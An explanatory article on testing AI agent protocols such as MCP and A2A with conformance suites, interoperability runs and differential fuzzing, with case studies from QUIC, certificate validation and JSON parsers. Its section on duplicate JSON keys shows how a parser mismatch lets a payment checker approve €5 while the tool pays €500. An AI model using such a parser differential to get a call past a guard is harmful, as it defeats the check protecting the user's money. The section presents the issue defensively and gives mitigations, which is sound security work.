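# Conformance suites, interoperability tests and differential fuzzing for AI agent protocols

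## What an agent protocol fixes, and three ways to test it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, often by calling a tool such as a database query, a web search or a bank transfer. An agent protocol is a published set of rules for the messages that carry those calls between programs written by different developers. Two are in wide use. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, in November 2024. Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another, in April 2025. As Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, connecting M models to N tools takes M × N integrations if each pair is connected separately, but only M + N with a common protocol such as MCP.

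The saving holds only if both sides interpret messages the same way. Most developers use an SDK (software development kit), a library that builds, parses and checks protocol messages for them. The MCP project's July 2026 release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its four main SDKs, so a mistake in one library can affect many applications at once.

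Engineers use three established kinds of test to look for such mistakes before deployment: conformance tests, interoperability tests and differential tests. They developed these tests on programs that mostly process the same input the same way every time. In an agent, a language model also reads the input, and its output can vary from run to run.

### One tool call, end to end

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier five euros, and the agent has a payment tool. (The example is constructed; the message format is real.)

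MCP has three participants: the host, the client and the server. The host is the AI application, such as a desktop chatbot or a coding assistant. A server is a program that offers tools, and the host creates one client to handle the connection to each server. Before calling a tool, the client can send a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, prose description and input schema. The schema is written in JSON Schema, a notation for constraints on data, such as which fields a message must contain, whether a value is text or a number, and what range it may fall in. The specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires a valid schema but leaves the description to the tool's author. In this example, the schema has a field `amount` of type `number`, and the description is "Pays a supplier".

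The host then merges the tools of all its servers into one list for the model. The host decides how to do this, because MCP "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs or manage the provided context", according to its overview, Model Context Protocol (2026). A host may load some tools only when a task needs them. It may also rename tools, since two servers can each offer one called `search`, and the specification recommends distinguishing them with a prefix or something similar. The tool name the model reads can therefore differ from the one the server receives.

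Next the model produces a call, which consists of a tool name and arguments. MCP does not define the form of this output either. The model in the example produces `"amount": 500`, which is correct if the tool counts in cents, but the tool's definition does not specify the unit.

An agent framework, the software between the model and the SDK, extracts the call from the model's output and routes it to the right server. The specification recommends that clients show the arguments to the user before sending them. This is a sensible precaution against many problems, but a user who sees "amount: 500" still isn't told the unit, which the model wasn't told either.

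Only now does the protocol become strict. The client SDK wraps the call in JSON-RPC 2.0, a short specification by the JSON-RPC Working Group (2010) for invoking a procedure in another program by means of JSON messages. A request has a version string, a method name, parameters and an identifier. The reply must repeat the identifier and must contain either a result or an error, never both. MCP adds its own requirements in Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026): the identifier may not be null, and every request must state the protocol version and the client's capabilities in a field called `_meta`. The payment request looks like this:

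```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_payment",
    "arguments": { "payee": "Example Ltd", "amount": 500 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The server SDK parses the message, and the specification defines exactly how the server should respond to many possible errors. If `_meta` lacks a required field, the server must reject the request with error code -32602. If the tool does not exist, the server returns a JSON-RPC error. If the tool exists but an argument is unacceptable (a date in the past, a value out of range), the server sends an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and an explanation that the model can use to correct itself. Servers must validate all tool inputs. In the example, the schema requires a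 number and the argument is a number, so the validator accepts it.

The tool is ordinary code. It receives 500 and may or may not divide it by a hundred before passing it to a bank. MCP has no rule about this and could hardly have one, since it has to carry payments, weather reports and file searches.

The server returns its answer as a list of content items (text, images, audio) and may add `structuredContent`, which since the July 2026 revision can be any JSON value. If the tool has an output schema, the server must conform to it and the client should check that it did. A tool that returns structured content should also return the same data as text, for older clients. The framework may then hold two copies of one result, and frameworks differ in what they pass to the model.

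The specification's own examples show how little the types can specify. One sample tool returns a temperature of 22.5. Its output schema gives the type as `number`, and the unit appears only in a description, "Temperature in celsius". Another sample tool on the same page returns "72°F" as text. Both results are valid, but if a framework passes them on without the output schema, the model gets a unit for only the second temperature.

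The July 2026 revision also relies more on the model. Earlier versions had sessions, which let a server tie one request to the next. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), sessions are gone, and a server that needs memory across calls issues an identifier, such as a shopping-basket number, that comes back as an ordinary argument in later calls. The model has to copy that identifier. The release post describes this as an advantage, because the model can see the identifier and pass it between tools. But it also means that linking requests, which the transport used to handle, now depends on the model, whose output can vary.

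### When the other side is an agent too

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines how two agents communicate when they may come from different vendors and neither can inspect the other's memory, tools or plans. A remote agent publishes an Agent Card, a JSON file with its identity, skills, address and authentication requirements. A client agent sends it a message made up of parts, each of which holds text, a file reference or structured data. The remote agent either replies directly or opens a task, which has an identifier and moves through defined states until it completes, fails, or is canceled or rejected. A task's outputs are called artifacts.

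These objects are precisely defined, and A2A offers three ways to transmit them, including JSON-RPC, but the content of a text part is undefined. The receiver of an MCP call is usually conventional code, so the server at least treats `amount` the same way in every call. An A2A message may go from one language model to another, and both models interpret it.

Earlier designers tried to put meaning into the protocol itself. FIPA ACL, an agent language of the 1990s and 2000s, defined its message types in formal logic and required the parties to share an explicit ontology, an agreed vocabulary of concepts and their relations. Petrova and colleagues argue that it stayed off the open web because it was heavyweight and depended on special platforms. MCP and A2A don't require an ontology. A model interprets natural-language descriptions of what tools and skills do, so developers can add a tool by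 describing it in a sentence. Petrova and colleagues see a loss of precision in this approach, at the same point as the gap in the payment example.

### Three tests and their oracles

Any test needs a way to decide whether an output is right, which testers call an oracle. The three methods differ mainly in where the oracle comes from.

A conformance test checks one implementation against the requirements of a specification, so its oracle is a written rule. The rule has to be normative, meaning that it binds implementers through a word such as MUST or SHOULD, and it has to have a consequence that a tester can observe. The `_meta` rule meets both conditions, since a tester can send a request without the protocol version and check for error -32602. The sample request in MCP's release post would work as an input because its `_meta` holds the client's name and version, which are optional, but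 neither of the two required fields. The request was presumably shortened for print, but a server that follows the specification exactly has to refuse it. The MCP project's conformance suite performs checks of this kind.

Other rules govern behavior that doesn't appear in the messages between the two parties. For example, clients should give tool errors to the language model so that it can try again. This happens inside the host, so a tester who watches only the messages may or may not see a retry, and won't learn why.

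An interoperability test runs two or more independent implementations against each other and checks that the exchange succeeds. It needs a working peer but not a written rule, so it is useful while a specification is still in draft. Its oracle is the successful exchange, so the strength of the test depends on what the testers count as success. It is easy to check that the client received a complete result, but this is weak evidence. A much stronger check is that the supplier's account went up by five euros, which requires someone to look at the account. A failed exchange does not by itself show which implementation is at fault.

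A differential test gives the same input to several implementations and reports where their outputs differ. It uses agreement between them as the oracle, so it needs only the implementations and a way to compare their outputs, without a rule or a peer. Testers sometimes choose one program as the reference and count every departure from it as an error, but then the reference's own mistakes become the standard.

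Differential testing combines well with fuzzing, the generation of large numbers of unusual or malformed inputs by program, because nobody has to work out the right answers in advance. Differential fuzzing feeds such inputs to several implementations and compares the results. Testers must then filter out the many differences that are harmless. For example, JSON-RPC fixes the code for an unknown method but leaves the wording of the error message to the server, so two correct servers can return different messages. Differences are harder to interpret when a system uses a language model, because its output may change when the same input is run again. A single difference between two systems is then no evidence that the systems themselves differ.

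### Two ways of getting 500 wrong

In the payment example, two banks might each run a server for the tool, with the same name, description and schema. The agent sends the number 500, meaning cents. One server treats the number as cents and pays out €5, while the other treats it as euros and pays out €500. This is a divergent misreading, in which two implementations interpret the same message differently. If both servers treat the number as euros, they both pay out €500 and their results agree. This is a shared misreading, in which several implementations interpret a message in the same wrong way.

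All of these cases pass schema validation, because 500 is a number whatever its unit. A schema could set a maximum of, say, 100, which would stop the €500 payment. But it would also stop a correct request for 500 cents, because the maximum doesn't specify a unit.

| Check | Oracle | One server pays €5, the other €500 | Both servers pay €500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | The tool's schema | Not detectable | Not detectable |
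| Conformance test | A written rule | Detectable if a rule gives the unit | Detectable if a rule gives the unit |
| Interoperability test | A successful exchange | Detectable if success includes the right sum | Detectable if success includes the right sum |
| Differential test | Agreement among servers | Detectable if the testers compare the sums paid | Not detectable |

The conditions in the table matter more than the verdicts. A conformance test drawn from the MCP specification alone would pass both banks, because MCP has no rule about money. The tool's author could add one by writing "amount in cents" in the tool's description. A tester could then check each server against that rule, and a server that pays €500 would fail even if another server did the same.

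The interoperability test and the differential test both require the sum that left the account. If both servers reply "Payment completed", comparing their messages reveals no difference, even when one bank has paid a hundred times as much as the other. The interoperability test also requires a record of the amount the agent intended to pay, so that it can be compared with the actual payment.

An interoperability test can miss an error even with a full view of the accounts. Suppose instead that the description gives the unit as cents, but the developers on both sides overlook this. The agent sends 5, meaning five euros, and the server pays five euros, as the user wanted. The interoperability test passes, and so does a differential test over servers with the same fault. Only a test based on the written rule would catch the error. Without one, the error stays hidden until somebody connects a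 server that follows the description, and the supplier receives five cents.

Protocol designers can narrow the gap by giving the missing information its own field. *Developer's Guide to AI Agent Protocols* (Saboo and Overholt, 2026) shows a checkout request in the Universal Commerce Protocol, a set of typed messages for placing orders. The request has a separate currency field, set to US dollars. A field like that would rule out confusing dollars with euros, but designers would still need a rule for whether 500 means dollars or cents, and a test that uses the rule.

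A pass from any of these methods therefore means little until the reader knows what the testers compared, what they used as the oracle, and what failures they could have missed.

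## QUIC: implementers testing against each other

QUIC is a transport protocol that encrypts data, carries it between two programs over the internet, and resends whatever gets lost. Google introduced it to replace the older protocols TCP and TLS. HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, runs on top of it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most of the internet's technical standards, took several years to standardize QUIC. Meanwhile, a dozen or so teams wrote their own QUIC programs from the same unfinished text and regularly ran them against each other. Conditions for interoperability testing are rarely this good, so the errors that this testing missed are informative.

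### What the IETF asks for

The IETF publishes its standards as numbered documents, called RFCs, at two maturity levels, Proposed Standard and Internet Standard. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) sets the conditions for Internet Standard, the higher level. A protocol must have at least two independent implementations that interoperate, and it must be widely deployed and successfully used. Its specification must have no known errors that would stop a new implementation from working with deployed ones.

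Before 2011 there was a level in between, Draft Standard, and a working group had to file an interoperability report to reach it. Housley and colleagues dropped the report because they considered deployment and use sufficient proof. *Guidance on Interoperation and Implementation Reports for Advancement to Draft Standard* (Dusseault and Sparks, 2009) is still useful for writing one. Dusseault and Sparks ask for a responsible author, a summary of how many implementations the testers covered, the method, and any features that caused trouble. They don't want a checklist of every MUST and SHOULD. Their example of an inadequate report consists of seven company names, with no explanation of how anyone knew the companies' products worked together. In a better one, on a protocol for audio and video, the testers found no implementation of one feature, and the working group removed it from the specification.

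Dusseault and Sparks also define independent implementations as those written by different people at different organizations, using different code and different protocol libraries. Success should come from the quality of the protocol, not from shared code or private understandings between the developers. If clarifications on a mailing list helped a lot, the report should mention it. By this definition, two MCP applications built on the same SDK are not independent, even if different companies made them.

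None of this required QUIC's developers to test anything. *QUIC*, the draft edited by Iyengar and Thomson (2019), became RFC 9000 at the lower level, Proposed Standard. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft that would replace the current rules, states that this level usually requires neither implementation nor operational experience, although the IETF's steering group may require them for a protocol that affects the core of the internet. The QUIC teams therefore did much more than the formal rule required of most protocols at that level, and did so while they could still change the text.

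### From a results matrix to the Interop Runner

The working group marked some drafts as implementation drafts so that everyone tested the same version. At each event, developers ran their clients against the other teams' servers and entered the results in a shared matrix, with a row for each client, a column for each server, and a letter for each feature that worked. Piraux, De Coninck and Bonaventure (2018) credit these events with exposing ambiguities in the specification as well as bugs in the implementations.

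A small made-up example shows how the matrix helps locate a fault. H stands for a completed handshake (the opening exchange that sets up encryption), D for data transfer, and R for resumption (a faster reconnection using keys from an earlier session).

| | Server A | Server B | Server C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Client A** | H D R | H D | H D R |
| **Client B** | H D | H D | H D |
| **Client C** | H D R | H D | H D R |

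Resumption fails in every pairing that involves B and works in all the others, so B's developers should check their own code first. But the matrix would look the same if A and C had both misread the resumption rule in the same way and B were the only correct implementation.

Filling in the matrix by hand was slow, and the results went out of date whenever someone changed their code. Seemann and Iyengar (2020), in *Automating QUIC interoperability testing*, presented the QUIC Interop Runner, a program that fills in the matrix on demand. Each team supplies its implementation as a container, a package that includes everything the implementation needs to run. For each test, the runner starts one client and one server and connects them through a simulated network, in which it can set the delay or drop packets. It gives both programs the name of a test case, such as `handshake`, `retry` or `resumption`,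 and the client tries to download files from the server.

The runner checks that the files arrived intact. In many test cases it also inspects the recorded packets, which it can decrypt because the programs save their keys. It does this because QUIC can often deliver a file without using the feature being tested. In the `retry` case, for example, the server has to make the client prove its address before it continues, and an intact file doesn't show that this happened. A program can also declare that it doesn't support a test case, and the runner records this separately from a failure.

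Ten implementations were using the runner in development when Seemann and Iyengar wrote about it. Soon afterwards it had 13, of which two had only a server and one had only a client. With 11 clients and 12 servers, each test case has 132 pairings, including implementations paired with themselves, which is too many to test by hand after every code change.

Even with automation, people still had to think of the test cases, and *Verifying QUIC implementations using Ivy* (2025) names this as the main limit of the runner and of similar test suites. *QUIC Testing, a Quick Replication*, an account by the software research company Galois of repeating some QUIC tests, points out that a second implementation provides some adversarial testing, since its developers may have read the specification differently. But the test is also limited by the peer, because how much of the specification it covers depends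 on what that peer happens to send.

### Errors in the best-scoring servers

In *Formal specification and testing of QUIC*, McMillan and Zuck (2019) looked for faults that pairwise tests had missed. They chose the four implementations with the best results in the interoperability matrix, but dropped one early because of compatibility problems with its encryption layer. They used a formal specification instead of a second implementation, both to generate messages and to check the replies.

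They wrote it in Ivy, a language for such specifications, as a set of rules about packets visible on the wire. One rule forbids a sender from using the same packet number twice. In simplified form it looks like this:

```
before packet_event {
  require ¬seq_used(src, content.seq);
  seq_used(src, content.seq) := true
}
```

Before each packet, the first line inside the braces checks that this sender has not used the number before, and the next line records that it now has. The tester checks a server by running these rules on every packet the server sends and reporting any `require` condition that is false. It produces input with a constraint solver, which looks for random packets that satisfy all the conditions. The tester can therefore act as a client that obeys the specification but behaves in ways no real client would, and respond to what the server sends back.

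The testing uncovered 27 errors. McMillan and Zuck sorted them by cause with the help of the developers:

| Cause | Errors | Crash | Broken rule | Stalled transfer | Needed unusual conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement not implemented | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Unexpected message order | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Unexpected parameter value | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Message racing a timer | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
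| Arithmetic overflow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code rarely run before | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Unknown | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | not known |
| **Total** | **27** | **12** | **13** | **2** | **18 of 23** |

The five missing requirements are the clearest examples of errors that interoperability testing misses. One server ignored the message a client uses to ask it to stop sending on a stream. An ordinary download never uses that message, so a test that downloads a file still passes. Only two of the 27 errors were already known. The 18 that needed unusual conditions would rarely come up between two well-behaved programs.

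One of these was a server that stopped sending altogether. QUIC lets a client move to a new network address mid-connection, as a phone does when it leaves a Wi-Fi network. The server should then send a challenge to check that the client is at the new address. This server waited for a timer before sending the challenge, and every change of address reset the timer. When the tester switched quickly between two addresses, the server never sent the challenge. McMillan and Zuck realized that an attacker who copied a client's packets and replayed them from another address might cause the same kind of failure, even against a server that followed the draft. A later version of the standard included defenses against this attack.

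Another server sometimes sent more data than intended, and the excess came from its own memory, much as in Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library. The tester detected this because the bytes didn't match those the server had sent earlier for the same position in the stream. This happened about once in 20,000 events, or once every 40 minutes of testing.

Four errors came at least partly from the text of the standard. In one case, the draft's sample code for detecting lost packets included a subtraction that could give a negative result, which the code did not allow for, and one server crashed as a result. Other teams that copied the code faithfully could have had the same fault, and comparing their programs would not have revealed it. In a later talk to the IETF, *Can formal specifications help?*, Zuck and McMillan divided the causes into misread specifications, ambiguous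 specifications and plain coding errors.

Earlier automated testing had found less. *Interoperability-Guided Testing of QUIC* (2018) applied symbolic execution, which works out the inputs that would send a program down each of its possible paths, to pairs of implementations. By McMillan and Zuck's count, it found two bugs in client interfaces and three crashes but no violations of the protocol, and only one of these errors took more than one message to trigger. All the errors McMillan and Zuck found themselves required a sequence of messages. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies tested different programs and different drafts of QUIC.

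McMillan and Zuck's method could miss a misreading shared by all the teams. If a server sent something that the formal specification forbade, either the server or the specification could be wrong, and in many cases McMillan and Zuck loosened the specification. They did so deliberately, and *Compositional Testing of Internet Protocols* describes using knowledge contained in the implementations to resolve ambiguities in the written standard. But this means that the specification used to judge the implementations came partly from those same implementations, so a shared misreading could have ended up in it.

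They also found that a large portion of the standard's statements, perhaps most, could not be usefully tested from outside. The draft required certain identifiers to be unpredictable, for example, and no general test can show that they are. It expected lost data to be sent again eventually, but a tester who hasn't seen the data yet can't tell if it is late or will never come. They tested only legal input too, so they did not check how servers handle illegal messages. (Generated input of the illegal sort is common in tests of certificate parsers.)

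Two correct QUIC programs can also behave very differently. *Same Standards, Different Decisions* (2020) compared 15 implementations on behavior such as how fast they send data and how they divide it into packets, and found large differences along with some bugs. Much of this variation is legitimate because the standard leaves such decisions to implementers, so a differential tester would have to filter it out.

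### How tolerant a receiver should be

In 1980 Jon Postel, an editor of the early internet standards, advised implementers to be "conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". This advice, known as the robustness principle, helped early networks work despite vague specifications and buggy programs. It also makes interoperability tests easier to pass. If a client omits a required field and the server accepts the message anyway, the exchange succeeds and the client's developer never learns of the mistake. A server that accepted the incomplete request printed in MCP's release post would hide the omission in the same way.

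When somebody writes a strict server, the old client fails with it. The client's users will probably blame the new server, since everything worked before. The server's developer can refuse the faulty messages and lose those users, or accept the messages too. If enough developers accept them, the mistake becomes an unwritten part of the protocol that every newcomer has to discover.

Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, warn against applying Postel's advice too broadly. They recommend "active maintenance", in which developers keep revising both the specification and their programs so that ambiguities decrease over time. They also make a case for "virtuous intolerance", where a program rejects faulty messages so that the sender's developers notice and fix the fault. This works if the sender still has developers, but a strict receiver may also shut out a device that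 nobody will ever update, harming its owner for someone else's mistake. That harm is small while a protocol is new and grows with every deployment, which is a good reason to be strict early.

A protocol can't grow unless programs tolerate unknown values. New versions add fields and options, and old programs have to ignore or decline them in the prescribed way. Dusseault and Sparks noticed that nobody can demonstrate this tolerance for a first version. The version field always has the same value, so no exchange shows what a program would do with a different one.

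TLS, the encryption protocol that secures most web traffic, had this problem. McMillan and Zuck recount that existing clients never requested future versions, so developers did not properly test how their servers responded to such requests, and many servers responded incorrectly. Browsers worked around the faulty servers by retrying with an older version. Attackers could then provoke the same retry to force a connection onto weaker encryption, as in the POODLE attack.

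The IETF's remedy is GREASE (Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility), which it published for TLS as RFC 8701 in 2020. GREASE reserves a set of values that will never have a meaning. Clients include some of them at random in ordinary connections, and a correct server ignores them as it would any other unknown value. A server that mishandles them fails while its developers are still working on it, rather than years later when a real extension appears. QUIC has its own reserved values, including version numbers that a client can send to check that a server answers with a list of the versions it supports. GREASE can show that a program tolerates unknown values, but not that it will implement the next extension correctly.

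### Why it worked for QUIC

QUIC had few implementers. A matrix of a dozen clients and servers fits on one screen, and the team behind each one can be reached by email. The standard's editors were part of the same group. Iyengar and Thomson edited the 2019 draft, and one of them co-wrote the Interop Runner while the other co-wrote the reply to Postel. When a test exposed an ambiguity, the people discussing it could fix the standard's wording as well as the code. McMillan and Zuck followed the text through nine drafts.

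This closeness had a drawback, which Dusseault and Sparks had anticipated in their remark about private understandings. Teams that meet regularly can agree on how to read an unclear sentence and forget to rewrite it. Their programs will work together, but a newcomer who has only the document may read the sentence differently. An agent protocol has many more newcomers, because anyone can publish an MCP server over a weekend, and its author may never hear of an interoperability event.

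Developers could also reproduce the failures well enough to fix them. A container and a simulated network let a developer rerun a failed test under nearly the same conditions. Even the memory leak, which depended on random input, recurred about every 40 minutes. If such failures arrive independently at that average rate, the chance of seeing no leak in four hours while the bug is still present is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25 percent, so a developer who sees none in that time can be fairly confident in the repair.

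A language model's errors can be measured as rates in the same way, but deciding what to count is harder. Each leaked byte violated a written rule, so one was enough to prove a bug. If a model passes 500 to a payment tool in one run and 5 in the next, at least one of the calls is wrong, but the tester can't tell which without a rule about the unit.

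## Certificates and JSON: comparing parsers on generated inputs

Unlike McMillan and Zuck's method, differential fuzzing needs no formal specification, and it can send illegal messages as well as legal ones. It works especially well on parsers, the parts of programs that turn incoming text or bytes into usable data. Most parsers are deterministic, so one run per input is enough.

### From a random program to a short bug report

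McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, described the method as his team had used it on C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. He called the evaluation of results the "ugliest problem in testing". Nobody knows what a randomly generated program of several hundred lines should print without working through it by hand. His team avoided most of that work with a loop:

1. A generator writes a random C program.
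2. Several compilers translate it, and the translated programs run.
3. If all the outputs agree, the system discards the test. If they differ, or if a compiler crashes or never finishes, the system keeps it.
4. The system shortens the test as far as it can.
5. A person looks at the short version and decides whether it shows a bug.

The input generator determines how much of a compiler is tested. McKeeman distinguished seven levels of input, from random characters up to complete programs built on a model. Random characters rarely got past the stage that splits text into words. Grammatically correct programs got further, and they revealed that one compiler rejected `1 == 1 == 1`, which is legal C. The comparisons became interesting once the generated programs could compile and run.

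False alarms then became a problem, because the C standard does not specify every result. For example, if a program shifts a number by more bits than the number has, two correct compilers may produce different answers. Whenever outputs differed, the system regenerated the program with a check around each arithmetic operation and dropped the test if a check failed.

The shortening step, also called shrinking, used 23 simple edits, such as deleting a statement, removing an `if` clause or changing a constant to 1. After each edit, the system reran the test and kept the edit only if the failure remained. It stopped when a full round of edits changed nothing. This typically cut a program of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines. It often took 10,000 compilations or more, which cost less than an engineer's time.

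McKeeman admitted that the developers of the tested software disliked the method. It kept reporting the same bug until somebody fixed it, and teams that already had a long list of customer complaints had little use for more bug reports.

### Certificates assembled from real ones

When a browser connects to a bank over TLS, the bank's server presents a certificate, a file that ties the server's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority signs the file and can also authorize other authorities, so the browser follows a chain of signatures up to an authority it already trusts. At each link, it has to check the dates, what the key may be used for, and whether the issuer was allowed to issue the certificate. A program that skips one of these checks may accept an impostor.

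Brubaker, Jana and colleagues tested these checks on a large scale in *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (2014). The libraries' own test sets were small. NSS, the library behind Firefox, came with 64 certificates, and MatrixSSL came with nine. Random bytes would not have helped, because they almost never form a readable certificate.

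The researchers scanned the internet and collected 243,246 certificates. To build a new one, their program copied each field from a different, randomly chosen certificate. It then added up to ten extensions, which are optional fields such as restrictions on a key's use, and gave rare values the same chance as common ones. It generated a new key and signed the result using an authority that all the tested programs trusted. It also filled in a matching issuer name, because otherwise every library would have stopped and checked nothing else. The resulting "frankencerts" were well formed but often made no sense. For example, an authority's certificate might lack permission to sign other certificates.

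Brubaker and colleagues compared eight libraries (OpenSSL, NSS, GnuTLS, CyaSSL, PolarSSL, MatrixSSL, OpenJDK and Bouncy Castle) and several browsers. They dropped cryptlib after discovering that it didn't verify certificate chains.

The researchers generated 8,127,600 frankencerts, of which 62,022 produced different results across the libraries. The test program grouped these by the combination of results. If one library accepted a certificate, a second rejected it with error 34 and a third rejected it with error 1, the certificate went into a group labeled 0-34-1. This gave 208 groups, which the researchers traced to 15 underlying causes by reading the source code. A few of the disagreements were harmless, but many came from serious security faults.

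MatrixSSL, for instance, accepted version 1 certificates as authorities, although the format has no field for whether the holder is one. Anyone with a valid version 1 certificate could therefore have issued certificates for any website. GnuTLS had the same fault because its code switched off one of the two settings that controlled the treatment of version 1 certificates, while a later function checked the other. No chain in the collection of real certificates would have triggered the GnuTLS fault. Four of the libraries also failed to check that a server's certificate was meant for use in TLS.

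GnuTLS once made that last check, but its developers removed it after complaints from people whose certificates carried the wrong value and worked with other libraries, which ignored the field. Thomson and Schinazi warned about this problem with tolerant receivers, which in this case led to the removal of a security check.

Brubaker and colleagues compared the reasons for rejecting a certificate as well as the verdicts. Every library should reject an expired certificate from an unknown issuer, so comparing verdicts alone shows nothing unusual. However, NSS, Safari, and Chrome on Linux reported only that the certificate had expired. Users often click past that warning because it usually means that an administrator forgot a renewal, whereas an unknown issuer means that the server may be an impostor.

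### Keeping the inputs that divide the programs

*NEZHA* (Petsios, Tang and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that uses the results of earlier tests to generate new inputs, which the frankencert generator did not do. The tool, also called NEZHA, makes small random changes to an input and runs all the programs on the changed version. It keeps that version for further changes if the programs respond in a combination that has not occurred before.

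The paper's example has two programs that check a version number. Program A accepts even numbers from 1 to 7, and program B accepts even numbers from 3 to 7. A tests for odd numbers first, while B tests the range first.

| Version | Program A | Program B | What NEZHA does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Error: odd | Error: odd | Keeps it, new combination |
| 0 | Error: out of range | Error: out of range | Keeps it, new combination |
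| 1 | Error: odd | Error: out of range | Keeps it, new combination |
| 2 | Accepts | Error: out of range | Reports a disagreement |

Many fuzzers keep an input only if it makes a program run code that has not run before. They would discard the number 1, since A has already reported an odd-number error and B has already reported an out-of-range error. NEZHA keeps it because the two errors have never occurred together. Adding 1 to it then gives 2, which exposes the disagreement.

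Petsios and colleagues ran NEZHA and the frankencert generator from the same starting certificates, with 10 million generated inputs each. NEZHA found 521 distinct disagreements among six TLS libraries, and frankencert found 10. A third tool, Mucerts, which was guided only by OpenSSL's code coverage, found 19 after six days.

These figures count combinations of error codes, and several combinations can have the same cause. In the earlier study, 208 groups had only 15 causes. So NEZHA did not necessarily find 52 times as many bugs. It also missed 3 of the disagreements that the frankencert generator found and 15 that Mucerts found. When Petsios and colleagues modified an ordinary coverage-guided fuzzer to monitor all six libraries at once, it found 400 disagreements, while NEZHA found none when it made random changes without guidance. Most of the improvement therefore came from feedback across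 all the programs, and tracking combinations of outputs added another 30 percent.

NEZHA can work without access to the programs' code, but only if their outputs are detailed. In an experiment with three libraries, it found far fewer discrepancies when they were limited to 32 error codes, and none when they were limited to 16.

One of the faults made LibreSSL misread dates. Most libraries read `201201010101Z` as January 1, 2012, but LibreSSL read it as December 1, 2020, so it could accept a certificate that had expired years before. Dates in certificates can use either of two formats, and a tag identifies which one applies. LibreSSL's developers had tried to enforce the standard's length rules more strictly than others did, and their code inferred the format from the length and ignored the tag. They fixed the fault within three days of the report.

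### Two amounts in one JSON object

JSON, the format of MCP messages and many A2A messages, is far simpler than a certificate, but its standard doesn't specify how parsers should handle duplicate names in an object, which matters for tool calls. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017; RFC 8259) defines an object as an unordered collection of name/value pairs. The names SHOULD be unique, which is a strong recommendation but doesn't forbid duplicates. For duplicates, the standard only describes what existing parsers do: many keep the last value, some report an error, and some return all the pairs.

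Suppose the payment tool's description now states that amounts are in cents, and a company has placed a checker between the agent and the tool. The checker refuses any payment above 10,000 cents, or €100. It receives these arguments:

```json
{ "payee": "Example Ltd", "amount": 500, "amount": 50000 }
```

| Parser's rule for a repeated name | If the checker uses it | If the tool uses it |
|---|---|---|
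| Keep the first value | Sees €5 and approves | Pays €5 |
| Keep the last value | Sees €500 and refuses | Pays €500 |
| Report an error | Refuses | Pays nothing |

If the checker keeps the first value and the tool keeps the last, the checker approves €5 and the tool pays €500. A user who does the checking can likewise see 500 on the screen and approve a payment of €5.

Neither parser has broken the JSON standard, so both pass a conformance test based on it. They would probably pass an interoperability test too, because ordinary clients usually build messages from a data structure that cannot hold the same name twice. A differential test finds the problem if its generator repeats names and the testers compare the parsed values. Comparing only whether each parser accepted the message would show no difference. A fuzzer might first find the disagreement in a message with forty fields, and McKeeman's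 shrinking would then reduce that message to something like `{"a":1,"a":2}`, which a developer can understand at a glance.

The checker can prevent the mismatch by rebuilding the message from the data it parsed, so that the tool receives only the amount the checker approved. It can also reject messages that repeat a name, although some people do this on purpose. The security company Bishop Fox found developers who put a comment in the first value and the real value in the second. A language model that writes its arguments as JSON text could also repeat a name by accident.

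the-bumble, in *json interop vuln labs*, published a working demonstration with an online shop, in which the cart service and the payment service read different quantities from the same order.

People who work on JSON have long known about this. The blog post *JSON Lesson* (2013) compared three definitions of the format. The one on json.org did not mention repeated names, the internet standard of the time recommended against them, and the JavaScript standard required parsers to keep the last value. In *JSON Duplicate Keys* (2013), Douglas Crockford, who popularized JSON, wrote that in a perfect world the SHOULD in the internet standard's recommendation would become a MUST, "but we can't". As a compromise, he suggested that a parser should reject repeated names and must keep the last value if it doesn't. The 2017 standard did not adopt this rule. In October 2025 a reader reported the standard's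 wording as an error on the grounds that it contradicts ECMA-404, a parallel JSON standard that doesn't require unique names. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) lists the report as rejected one day later.

Some libraries have since become stricter. According to Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025), Go's original JSON parser keeps the last value when a name is repeated and ignores capitalization in names, so `amount` and `Amount` can end up in the same field. Version 2 does neither by default. If only one side of an exchange upgrades, the two sides can start to interpret the same message differently.

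Surveys suggest that such differences are common. Bishop Fox examined 49 JSON parsers, and PortSwigger reported that every programming language in the survey had at least one parser with potentially risky behavior. The parsers differed on repeated names, number formats, comments and damaged characters, among other things. Jake Miller, who led the work, pointed out that nearly all of these differences are harmless within a single parser and so do not count as vulnerabilities in any of them. As a result, no particular developer is responsible for fixing them.

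Kivalo and Ginzboorg (2026), in *Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers*, ran a differential fuzzer on parsers from several languages and found exploitable disagreements in 59.7 percent of the pairs they tested. Because the inputs were malformed or ambiguous, the figure shows how often a deliberate search can find a disagreement between two parsers, but not how often parsers disagree on everyday messages.

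### Servers behind other servers

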